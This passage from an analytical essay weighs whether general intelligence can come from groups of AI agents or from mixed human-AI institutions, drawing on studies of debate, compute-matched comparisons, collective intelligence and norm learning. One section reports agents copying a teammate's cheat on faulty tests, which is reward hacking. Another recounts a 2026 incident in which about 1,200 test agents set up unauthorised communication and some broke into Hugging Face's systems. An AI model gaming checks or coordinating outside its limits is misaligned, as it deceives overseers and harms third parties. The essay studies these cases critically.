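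Chang's evidence for verification comes from mathematics problems with false hints. GPT-5.1 accepted the hint in 11.4 per cent of cases, whereas the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. Chang attributes this to more capable models being better at finding reasons for a wrong answer. When a separate judge checked GPT-5.1's reasoning against its answers and made it try again if they conflicted, the rate fell to zero. The system accepted 88 per cent of valid hints, but Chang doesn't report how many GPT-5.1 accepted without the judge, so we can't tell whether the judge made it reject more of them.

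On questions about what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75 per cent on Chang's measure of safety and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20 per cent. All the models scored at least 96 per cent on questions about what is observed. Chang also makes a testable prediction that no model will bring the two scores within 10 points of each other through scaling or training in reasoning alone. His results stop at GPT-5.2, which is several generations old, so they don't show whether current models still have the gap.

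Even if AGI needs these functions, as Chang argues, they don't have to come from a group. Developers often build useful harness features into later models, and a model could learn to check its own reasoning. Chang replies that training a model to reason produces only a fluent imitation of deliberation. But by a capability criterion, an imitation that catches the same mistakes is just as good.

### Societies of thought inside one model

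Experiments by Kim, Lai and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to reason through a kind of internal debate. The researchers compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, on 8,262 problems with that of similar models without this training. After allowing for its greater length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions followed by answers and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective.

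To test whether this helps, they used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that occurs with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

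In another experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers in the right format began to produce reasoning that included self-questioning and changes of perspective, without any examples of dialogue. Small models also improved faster when first trained on conversations instead of monologues.

Kim, Lai and colleagues call this a "society of thought". There is good evidence that internal dialogue improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that it involves several thinkers. Expressing surprise also made the model check its work and try other approaches more often, but a single thinker can do both. The researchers used an AI judge to identify the separate voices in the reasoning. They had tested it on transcripts of real debates, which always had more than one speaker, so the test couldn't show how often the judge finds several voices in a monologue.

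One model can get some of the benefits of a debate without any other agents. Good organisation may still be important for general intelligence, but it could be the organisation of a single model's reasoning.

### Comparisons with equal computing power

Groups of agents often look better than single agents because they use more computation. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that an early Anthropic research system, in which a lead agent directed several others, outperformed a single agent by more than 90 per cent. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to higher token use. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

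A fairer test gives the single agent the same resources as the group, for example by letting it answer a question five times independently and choose the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies for such comparisons. In 53 of the 123 cases where a group beat a single answer, the group did no better, or did worse, than several independent answers. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than these or other baselines with matched resources.

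One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and two rounds of debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. A simple vote among five answers reached 74.7 per cent, so the debate had undone part of the benefit of asking five times.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why discussion can make a group of agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 per cent chance of correcting its answer, and a right agent has a 10 per cent chance of being talked out of it. After one round, a group that starts at 60 per cent accuracy rises to 66 per cent, while a group that starts at 85 per cent falls to 81 per cent. Discussion lowers accuracy in any group that starts above 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, so improving the agents can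 make debate between them less useful.

If all the agents have the same information, discussion can't add any, though it may help them use what they have. Groups have more to gain when each member knows something different. Suppose three agents each see one of three coin tosses and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, but all three together can always get it right. In practice, agents may not share their information well enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-choice question among agents running an open model, they chose the right answer after debate less often than random guessing would.

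*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as groups on questions that require several linked facts, when both had the same limit on reasoning tokens. Results on longer tasks vary more. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools and instructions and matching the total number of steps. The table shows the percentage change in average score from single agents to groups.

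| Task | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Using a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited groups because agents could look into filings, news and other sources at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see.

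Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate this effect from the differences between the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the threshold may differ for newer ones.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that more agents are always better, but weaker evidence against the patchwork hypothesis. That hypothesis relies on agents having complementary skills, which agents that all run on the same model don't have. The large gain in financial analysis shows that a group can do much better than one agent on suitable work, but the gain came from agents working in parallel rather than combining different kinds of expertise. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial.

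### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Organisation can also determine whether a group succeeds at all. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities but contributed little mathematics.

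Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a map of how the theorems depend on one another, so an agent can see what to prove next without remembering the whole project. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

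The shared map served some of the functions of Chang's persistence level, and Lean did the verification. This is good evidence that coordination can turn failure into success, though it was not a controlled experiment. It isn't an example of patchwork AGI, since the agents ran on one broad model and worked on one kind of problem. It also doesn't rule out that one agent could have done the work with the same map and more time. If there were 50 agents, they did 550 days of work in total, so one agent working at the same rate might have finished in about a year and a half.

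Lean also protected the group from its members' mistakes by rejecting invalid proofs, so that no agent could build on them, but most work has no check as reliable.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave 20,111 agents programming problems with a faulty check, a test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, but agents could report the fault.

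Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the shared record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents could learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

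The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such an outbreak would start in ordinary use. Part of the effect came from the instructions rather than from other agents. Telling single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 out of 68 cheat.

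Even so, the experiments are good evidence that an assessor can't predict a group's behaviour by testing its members separately. A group also looks more capable than it is if it passes its tests by copying a cheat.

Copying can cancel the advantage of having more agents. If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the first agent's answer, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as one agent.

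## General intelligence in institutions of people and machines

Most AI agents work alongside people. A bank's agents may share a loan application with a clerk, a manager and an auditor, all working under the bank's rules. An *institution* is a set of roles, rules and procedures that continues when the people or machines filling the roles change. Some researchers think that intelligence has always belonged to societies and institutions more than to individuals, and that adding AI to societies and institutions may produce general intelligence.

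### The argument from social intelligence

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the popular idea of a single machine that improves itself until it outthinks everyone. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) apply much the same reasoning to AGI in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute.

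1. Human intelligence is already collective. People think with language, facts and methods that earlier generations built up, and nobody has to work everything out again.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy, and not from better individual brains.
3. Institutions can therefore do things that none of their members can do or even understand.
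4. Institutions depend on roles, and who fills a role matters less than whether they perform it. A court needs a judge, but not any particular judge. AI can therefore fill some of the roles.
5. The next leap will come from mixed societies of people and AI, and AGI may arrive in this form instead of as a single mind.

The DeepMind Institute essay comes close to an organisational criterion. In a passage that Neely quotes in *Agent networks* (2026), it locates a network's intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and makes taking part in institutions a condition of general intelligence.

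Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who both helped write the essay, had earlier used a different criterion. In Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, they wrote that AGI may already be here, because models approach or exceed individual people on a growing range of cognitive tasks. This criterion compares one model with one person, so it doesn't require a network of agents and people.

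### Whether society does the thinking

The first premise is clearly true in the sense that individual thinking depends on society. A child who grew up alone would have no language, and hardly anyone could rediscover algebra. But this dependence doesn't show that society itself thinks, just as a violinist's dependence on a violin maker doesn't mean that the maker plays the concert. Adams and Aizawa made a similar objection to the extended mind thesis. Showing that a society thinks requires cases in which several people share the thinking while it is going on.

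The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described such a case in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Close to land, the crew worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors on opposite sides of the bridge took compass bearings of landmarks and telephoned them to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship was near where the lines crossed. The chart contained the work of surveyors whom nobody on board had met.

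Hutchins called navigation by a ship's crew *distributed cognition*, meaning that people and their tools carry out the thinking together. The inputs, the memory and the calculation were in different places, so studying any one sailor's mind would not have explained how the ship found its position. Once, the ship lost power as it entered harbour and its main compass failed. The crew had to do extra arithmetic for every bearing, and after some confusion they settled into an efficient way of dividing the work that nobody had planned.

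This is good evidence that a group can organise its thinking in a way that no member has in mind, but weaker evidence that the group could do something its members couldn't. On the open sea, where there was more time, one sailor did the whole job alone. The crew needed a team near land because the fixes had to come quickly. Speed can be a real ability, since a fix is useless if it comes too late to keep the ship off the rocks, but it isn't a kind of understanding that the individual lacked.

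Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim with the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". This doesn't follow from his ignorance. A rabbit doesn't understand how the number of rabbits affects the number of foxes, but we don't infer from this that the meadow is more intelligent than the rabbit. Some official in the city may also have understood the accounts and their effect.

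The accounting system coordinated more grain than the scribe could have managed from memory, so by a capability criterion it was better than him at that task. But he could also bargain, learn a song and bring up a child, which makes him more *generally* intelligent. The whole city, which included singers and parents, could match his range better than the accounting system could. But that argument depends on the city itself being the thinker, which the accounts alone don't show.

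### Whether organisation drove the earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues support the second premise partly with the *social brain hypothesis*, that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Biologists still disagree about this. Alex DeCasien and colleagues, in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, so neither result is decisive.

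The historical part of the premise is more convincing. Human brains have changed little since the invention of writing, so better brains can't explain why people can now build aeroplanes. The inference to AI is weaker because it assumes that future gains will have the same source. People relied on organisation partly because they could not enlarge their brains or copy what another person knew, whereas engineers can enlarge a model and copy what it has learned.

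Evans and colleagues add to this difficulty by describing a language model as trained on the accumulated results of human social thinking. If a single model can absorb much of what a society has learned, it may depend on that society less than a person does. Evans and colleagues could answer that new knowledge still requires experiments, criticism and disagreement, though a single model can supply some of the disagreement by itself.

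### Whether humanity already qualified

If a society can be generally intelligent, human societies presumably were so long before computers. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He compares it to a self-regulating system that includes all living things.

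A society passes any test of human ability almost automatically, because it can send a member with the relevant skill, such as a surgeon for heart surgery or a Finnish poet for Finnish poetry. It would also have passed in 1950, so passing in 2026 is not evidence of any advance in AI.

One way to repair the criterion is to compare the same institution with and without its machines. Suppose a tax office settles 70 per cent of difficult cases correctly with its staff alone and 85 per cent when they use AI, a gain of 15 percentage points. To see how much of the gain came from the AI's skill, the office would also have to test a program that only retrieves documents, since simpler tools, even telephones, might add a few points.

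A higher threshold would also help. Existing institutions don't meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence just because they outperform one person.

The objection that humanity already qualified applies to anyone who uses the social view to decide whether AGI is here. It may not matter to Evans and colleagues, who doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning and mainly want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. That recommendation can be sound even if no date marks the arrival of AGI.

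### What is artificial when people supply the judgement

"Artificial" can mean made by people or made of machines. Courts and stock exchanges are artificial in the first sense. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument by Danzig (2022) that bureaucracies and markets are already a kind of "artificial" intelligence. The administration of ancient Rome might have been an artificial general intelligence in the first sense, which is a good reason to use the second sense when asking about AGI.

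An institution that mixes people and machines is only partly artificial. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people may make their idea of patchwork AGI trivial, since a system with a human in it can easily do what humans do. They reply that the scope and agency of the human contribution matter. If AI agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical ones, they still count the system as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

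Suppose a network of agents designs a house, orders the materials and hires a bricklayer to follow its plans. Tomašev and colleagues' rule seems right to let this network count as artificial general intelligence, and to exclude agents that an architect uses to order bricks for a house the architect designed.

The rule is less reliable when a narrow task contains the hardest part of the work. Suppose the agents also pay a structural engineer to look over the plans for ten minutes, and she notices that the roof would collapse. Her task is small and she has no say in the objectives, but the house would not stand without her. The scope of a person's task is therefore a poor measure of how much intelligence they supply. A better test would be to replace the engineer with a layperson who has the same checklist and see whether the layperson also finds the flaw.

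A different problem with the rule about agency is that whoever sets a system's objectives controls the system but need not supply its intelligence. A patient can decide to have an operation without knowing any surgery. If people chose the goals and a network of machines did everything else, the network would still be an artificial source of general ability. Agency matters a great deal for safety, the main concern of Tomašev and colleagues, but less for deciding whether the intelligence belongs to the people or the machines.

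### A hospital that replaces its staff

An imaginary hospital shows how these rules can conflict. Its 100 staff make 100 *hard decisions* a week, which are decisions that a layperson with written instructions would usually get wrong. Machines take over one role at a time, in the order in the table, and patients do equally well throughout.

| Role | Staff | Hard decisions a week | Posts held by machines so far | Hard decisions made by machines so far |
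|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 20 | 5 | 20% | 5% |
| Diagnosis | 8 | 40 | 28% | 45% |
| Planning treatment | 7 | 25 | 35% | 70% |
| Management | 5 | 5 | 40% | 75% |
| Nursing and surgery | 60 | 25 | 100% | 100% |

Machines make most of the hard decisions once they plan treatment, but they direct the hospital only after they take over management. The hospital could not meet the rule about scope and agency before that point. Even then, the remaining people make a quarter of the hard decisions, so their work may not be narrow enough. If we count posts, the hospital remains mostly human until the last step.

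A capability criterion gives the same result for the hospital at every stage, because patient outcomes never change. It measures how capable the hospital is, but not how much of that capability is artificial. The share of hard decisions made by machines seems the best of the three measures of this, because it depends on who has the skill rather than who is on the payroll or in charge. It's still imperfect because it counts hard decisions equally, even though one may save a life and another may only shorten a wait.

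The example assumes that a machine can take over a role without changing the results, as the fourth premise requires. Real roles are rarely defined well enough for this. A nurse changing a bed may notice that a patient's speech has become slurred, although this is not one of her listed duties. Trade unions use such gaps when they organise a "work-to-rule", a protest in which employees do only what their contracts and procedures require. This slows an organisation down because the written rules leave out much of what people do. A machine that performed only the written role could have the same effect.

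Replacing people with machines can also remove the independence that a procedure relies on to catch mistakes. Suppose a doctor makes a dangerous mistake in 2 per cent of prescriptions and a pharmacist catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, so 0.2 per cent reach patients. Machines then take over both roles within the same procedure, and each is as accurate as the person it replaces when tested alone. If both run on the same model, the second may share the first one's blind spots and catch only four out of ten of its mistakes. The share of prescriptions reaching patients with a dangerous mistake would then rise to 1.2 per cent, six times as high as before.

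### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

The third premise implies that a group's ability is more than the sum of its members' abilities. Psychologists have looked for evidence of this by testing groups as they test individuals. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), studied 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources.

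Woolley and her colleagues found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in scores, much as *g* accounts for a large part of the variation between individuals. The factor *c* also predicted how well groups did on a later task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

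More surprisingly, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence and with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they took turns speaking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on reading emotions.

Other researchers soon challenged these findings. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns and the number of women made no reliable difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the available data and concluded that it gave little support to a general factor.

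The largest reply, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), came from Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley. They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. The size of this dataset makes it likely that some such factor exists. It is less certain how independent the factor is of individual intelligence, because that seems to depend on the tasks and on how researchers measure collaboration.

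Even the original result would support only a modest version of the third premise. It shows that groups differ consistently in how well they use their members, but not that a group can do a wider range of things than the people in it or understand anything they don't. Most of the groups also met for only a few hours, so they had little in common with a hospital whose procedures have developed over decades.

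### The same members under different rules

The effect of organisation is easier to isolate with AI agents, because an experimenter can give identical agents different rules. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, set a puzzle with 12 possible answers and divided 16 clues between several agents. Each agent copied out its clues. The rules required each copy to be checked against the original before it could go into a shared table, from which a final agent chose the answer.

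A group of three agents with two clues each was right 26 per cent of the time. A group of four agents with four different clues each, covering all 16 between them, was always right. The four-agent group used a small language model and beat a loosely organised system running a model almost nine times larger by 58 percentage points. That system had the same clues and made as many calls, but nothing ensured that all the relevant clues reached the final decision.

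Human groups have a similar weakness. Han cites a review of 65 studies of groups in which each member knew something the others didn't. These groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone already knew and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

In a simulation with agents that sometimes lied for their own benefit, checking a tenth of the reports raised accuracy from 27 to 54 per cent. This helped more than a moderate improvement in the agents' own information. But penalties made no difference when nobody could tell a false report from a true one. Han also tried to observe the effect in actual language models, but could not because the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

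Better models can make some rules unnecessary. In three other kinds of task, Han compared useful rules with deliberately broken versions, such as credentials that no longer showed which agent was the expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with the useful rules than with the broken ones, apparently because it could work out what it needed from the original information. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a lot from the useful rules. Each condition had only ten trials, but the explanation is plausible, since a capable agent can sort out muddled records. Even a very capable agent, though, still depends on others to pass on facts it has no other way to learn.

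The puzzles are artificial and the groups contain no people, so these experiments don't measure how much institutions contribute to intelligence in general. They are good evidence that organisation can matter more than the quality of the members, and that the relative importance of the two may change as the members improve.

### Törnberg's proposed experiments

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes extending this method to large, lasting populations of agents. He begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test worked. The agents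 had created something like an institution, which helped them act in ways they were not supposed to.

Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. Two populations of agents would have the same models, tasks and resources. In one, reviewing other agents' papers might be voluntary, as it mostly is for human scientists. In the other, the people or organisations running the agents would have to earn credits from adequate reviews before they could submit papers. Researchers could then compare how many real discoveries each population made, and how many errors it found in papers containing known mistakes.

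They would also separately measure *alignment*, which here means whether a population keeps to the objectives and limits people have set. A single score wouldn't be enough, because in the July incident better coordination made the agents both more capable and more dangerous.

Törnberg suggests seven principles to test: institutions should make those who benefit contribute, hold authority to account, separate conflicting functions, protect independent judgement, reward correction, leave overall direction to people and revise their own rules. Some of these principles may conflict. For example, publishing every decision makes authority easier to question but may also help agents coordinate in secret.

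This proposal has no results yet. Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that follows five of the principles, but it has only one set of rules, so it provides no comparison. He also designed and runs it, so independent tests would be more persuasive. If the same agents proved narrow under one set of rules and general under another, organisation would clearly be a cause of general intelligence. Someone who defends capability as the criterion could accept that.

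### When people and AI work together

According to the fifth premise, mixtures of people and AI will be especially intelligent. We can test whether a mixture does better than people alone, or better than whichever of the two is better alone. If a person gets 70 per cent of cases right, an AI system gets 90 per cent and the pair gets 80 per cent, the mixture passes the first test but fails the second.

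In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) used 106 experiments to compare human-AI combinations with people alone and with the better of the two partners alone. On average, the combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner. They tended to do worse than the better partner on decision tasks, and did relatively better on tasks that involved creating something.

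Combinations of people and AI tended to beat both partners when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who are good at a task also know when to ignore bad advice. In the example above, a person who overruled the AI at random in a fifth of the cases would lower the score from 90 to 86 per cent. If the two made independent mistakes and someone could always tell which was right, the score would be 97 per cent.

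The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. Newer studies have also found that people working with an AI can fail to make full use of its knowledge. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored about 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors apparently did not know how to use GPT-4 or did not believe its answers.

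A different arrangement can produce the opposite result. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues had doctors and language models diagnose 2,133 medical cases independently, then used a program to combine their answers. Mixed groups diagnosed more accurately than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. No doctor had to decide whether to trust a model, which may be why this worked better than giving each doctor a chatbot.

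AI can also take the place of a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) studied 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. On average, teams with AI did little better than individuals with AI, but they produced more of the very best ideas.

These results partly support the fifth premise. Mixed groups can be better than either people or machines alone, but someone has to arrange them so that each side corrects the other. The advantage may be temporary. If models become better than people at nearly everything and stop making mistakes that people would catch, human help will lower the quality of many decisions. There may still be good reasons to keep people involved, but they would concern who has the right to decide, not how intelligent the group is.

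### RAND's claim about a distributed superintelligence

*Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, published by RAND in 2026, makes the much stronger claim that a distributed superintelligence is already here. It argues that as models and agents spread and coordinate, they collectively achieve things that no single model can.

Calling an ecosystem of AI agents superintelligent requires more than showing that it has abilities no single model has. A translation program and a chess program can together translate and play chess, which neither can do alone, but the pair is not superintelligent. The claim also requires a comparison with people and a reason to treat millions of agents as one system, when many have never exchanged a message and some work against each other. For example, agents that send spam and agents that block it both belong to the ecosystem, but their abilities don't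 combine.

RAND's summary doesn't say what evidence would count against the claim. There are at least three tests that it could fail.

- *Cutting the connections*: if the agents could no longer communicate but did nearly as well as before, their achievements would be many separate ones and not those of a collective.
- *Matching the resources*: if one of the best models, with the same tools and computing power, could do everything the network does, the abilities would not depend on the network.
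- *Setting a human standard*: if the network could not outperform large groups of experts across most subjects, it would not be a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

Nobody could disconnect all the world's agents, but researchers could run the first two tests on a large sample. The agents in the July incident might pass the first test, since sharing discoveries probably helped them get further than they would have alone. They would be much less likely to pass the third, because all their known successes were in one field.

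Researchers who take collective AI seriously are more cautious than RAND. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news article on the work of Tomašev and his colleagues, reports that they see no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence. They also accept that AGI may arrive as a single model.

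The effects we can see in politics, science and everyday decisions are not enough to show that such a system is intelligent, because the printing press also had large effects without being intelligent. A supporter of RAND's claim therefore couldn't point to them in place of tests. RAND also advises governments to pay attention to freely available models and agents as well as to the leading laboratories. That advice doesn't depend on the claim, because millions of ordinary agents could do a lot of damage without forming a superintelligence.

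## Whether rules, oversight and sound judgement belong in the definition

An institution's rules help its members work together and also determine whose goals it serves and who can stop it. A network of people and machines could be good at nearly everything while working for a criminal or answering to nobody. Some people would refuse to call such a system generally intelligent, and they may have any of three requirements in mind.

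- *Norm competence*: the system must be able to understand and follow norms, the shared standards by which a group approves or disapproves of behaviour.
- *Good values*: the system must care about the right things.
- *Legitimate governance*: people with the right to do so must set the system's goals and check its actions.

A person can have norm competence, or be under legitimate control, without having good values. A good con artist needs to know exactly when people trust each other, and a prisoner under legitimate control may have terrible values. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses a similar distinction in the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who defined a sense of justice as the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them and be moved to act from them. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive abilities, but being moved by them is a matter of values.

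### Learning a group's unwritten rules

Norm competence is arguably part of general intelligence because many tasks require it. A new worker in a care home has to work out, usually without being told, who may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) lists three things a norm-capable agent should do: identify the relevant norms, notice when someone breaks them, and decide whether to follow them given the consequences. The last ability matters in an emergency, when a nurse should run down a corridor where nobody normally runs.

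*A Definition of AGI* assigns two of its 100 points to understanding human behaviour, societies and institutions. It treats this as general knowledge, which is different from working out the rules of a particular workplace.

The care home example comes from *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI can learn such rules. It puts a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café, where a hidden rule applies to the newcomer and to five to nine other characters. The rule might be to leave by a certain door or to queue in a zigzag. A red X appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then has to complete errands in new situations without breaking it, although the shortest route always does.

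Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. It learned mostly from its own penalties. In one run, it wrongly inferred that nobody was allowed near members of another group, and did not revise this while other characters went near them 173 times without a penalty.

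The human score of 88 per cent isn't typical, because Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each rule. Each of 50 people tried two of 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. The comparison shows that the tasks are solvable, but not that most people would beat Opus 5.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in a newcomer to a group of AI agents that shared their answers only with those who followed a rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". The newcomer tended to copy the group's irrelevant habits along with the rule, even when it was penalised for doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check by Li and colleagues, never mistaking a habit for the rule. One possible reason is that the check marked offences with a red X, which identified them more clearly than the group's silence did.

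Inferring unwritten rules is probably too strict a requirement for general intelligence, because some autistic people find it hard and are no less generally intelligent. Following a rule once someone has explained it is a better candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol can usually do this, at least in a simple simulation.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) denies that systems built to optimise can recognise norms or bear responsibility for following them. The NormGym results count against this if recognising a norm means adjusting one's behaviour to it. If it means something that behaviour can't reveal, no performance test could show whether a system does it. Either way, norm competence as an ability fits easily into a capability criterion, as one more thing a general system should be able to do.

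### Bakshi's argument from law and institutions

A more ambitious argument is that general intelligence has preconditions that more computing power can't replace. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi of the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran and Sridharan draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 of them. He examines six in depth:

- connecting symbols to the things they stand for
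- reasoning about causes
- having a body
- taking part in the transmission of culture
- taking part in institutions
- reasoning about other people's incentives.

Bakshi's argument about institutions relies on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out eight principles of lawmaking. Laws should be general, public, clear and reasonably constant. They should not apply retroactively, contradict each other or demand the impossible, and officials should apply them as written. Bakshi infers that an agent must be able to reason about, track and follow all eight to take part in a rule-governed order instead of serving as a tool within it.

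However, most of Fuller's principles are duties of lawmakers. A citizen can't make a law clear or stop it from applying to the past, and living under secret and contradictory laws doesn't make people less intelligent. Bakshi's requirement makes more sense if it means the ability to notice such defects. An examiner could test this by giving a system regulations that contain a contradiction and a retroactive clause, and asking what is wrong with them.

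Bakshi also argues that a model trained on court judgments has only the products of the legal system, because it has never decided a case that later judges cited. A law student has never decided such a case either. The student may become a judge one day, while the law may forbid a machine to do so, but that would restrict what the machine is permitted to do rather than what it is able to do, as with the engineer's signature on a design.

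Bakshi defines general intelligence by capability, as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. He keeps a precondition on his list only if a system without it would fall short of that definition. In his account, institutions are therefore a precondition for general intelligence and not part of its definition. If a machine with no role in any institution met the definition, Bakshi would have to conclude that taking part in institutions was not a precondition. He leaves open whether the role of institutions makes an individual AGI "insufficient or merely incomplete".

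### Non-reducibility and its predictions

Bakshi borrows an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to show that progress on one precondition won't bring the others. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer are all money, but they have no physical property in common that makes them money, so no law of physics could replace the economics of money. Bakshi thinks his preconditions are *non-reducible* in the same way, because each belongs to its own level of description, such as computation, culture or law. He concludes that no single advance in design and no amount of scaling alone can produce AGI.

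The conclusion doesn't follow, because we can cause something even when we can't explain it by reducing it to something else. Economics may not reduce to physics, but a physical machine that prints money can cause inflation. A growing child gets better at both reasoning about causes and following rules, although neither ability explains the other. Likewise, a single change to a model's training could improve both abilities.

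Bakshi makes five predictions and states in advance what would refute each one.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
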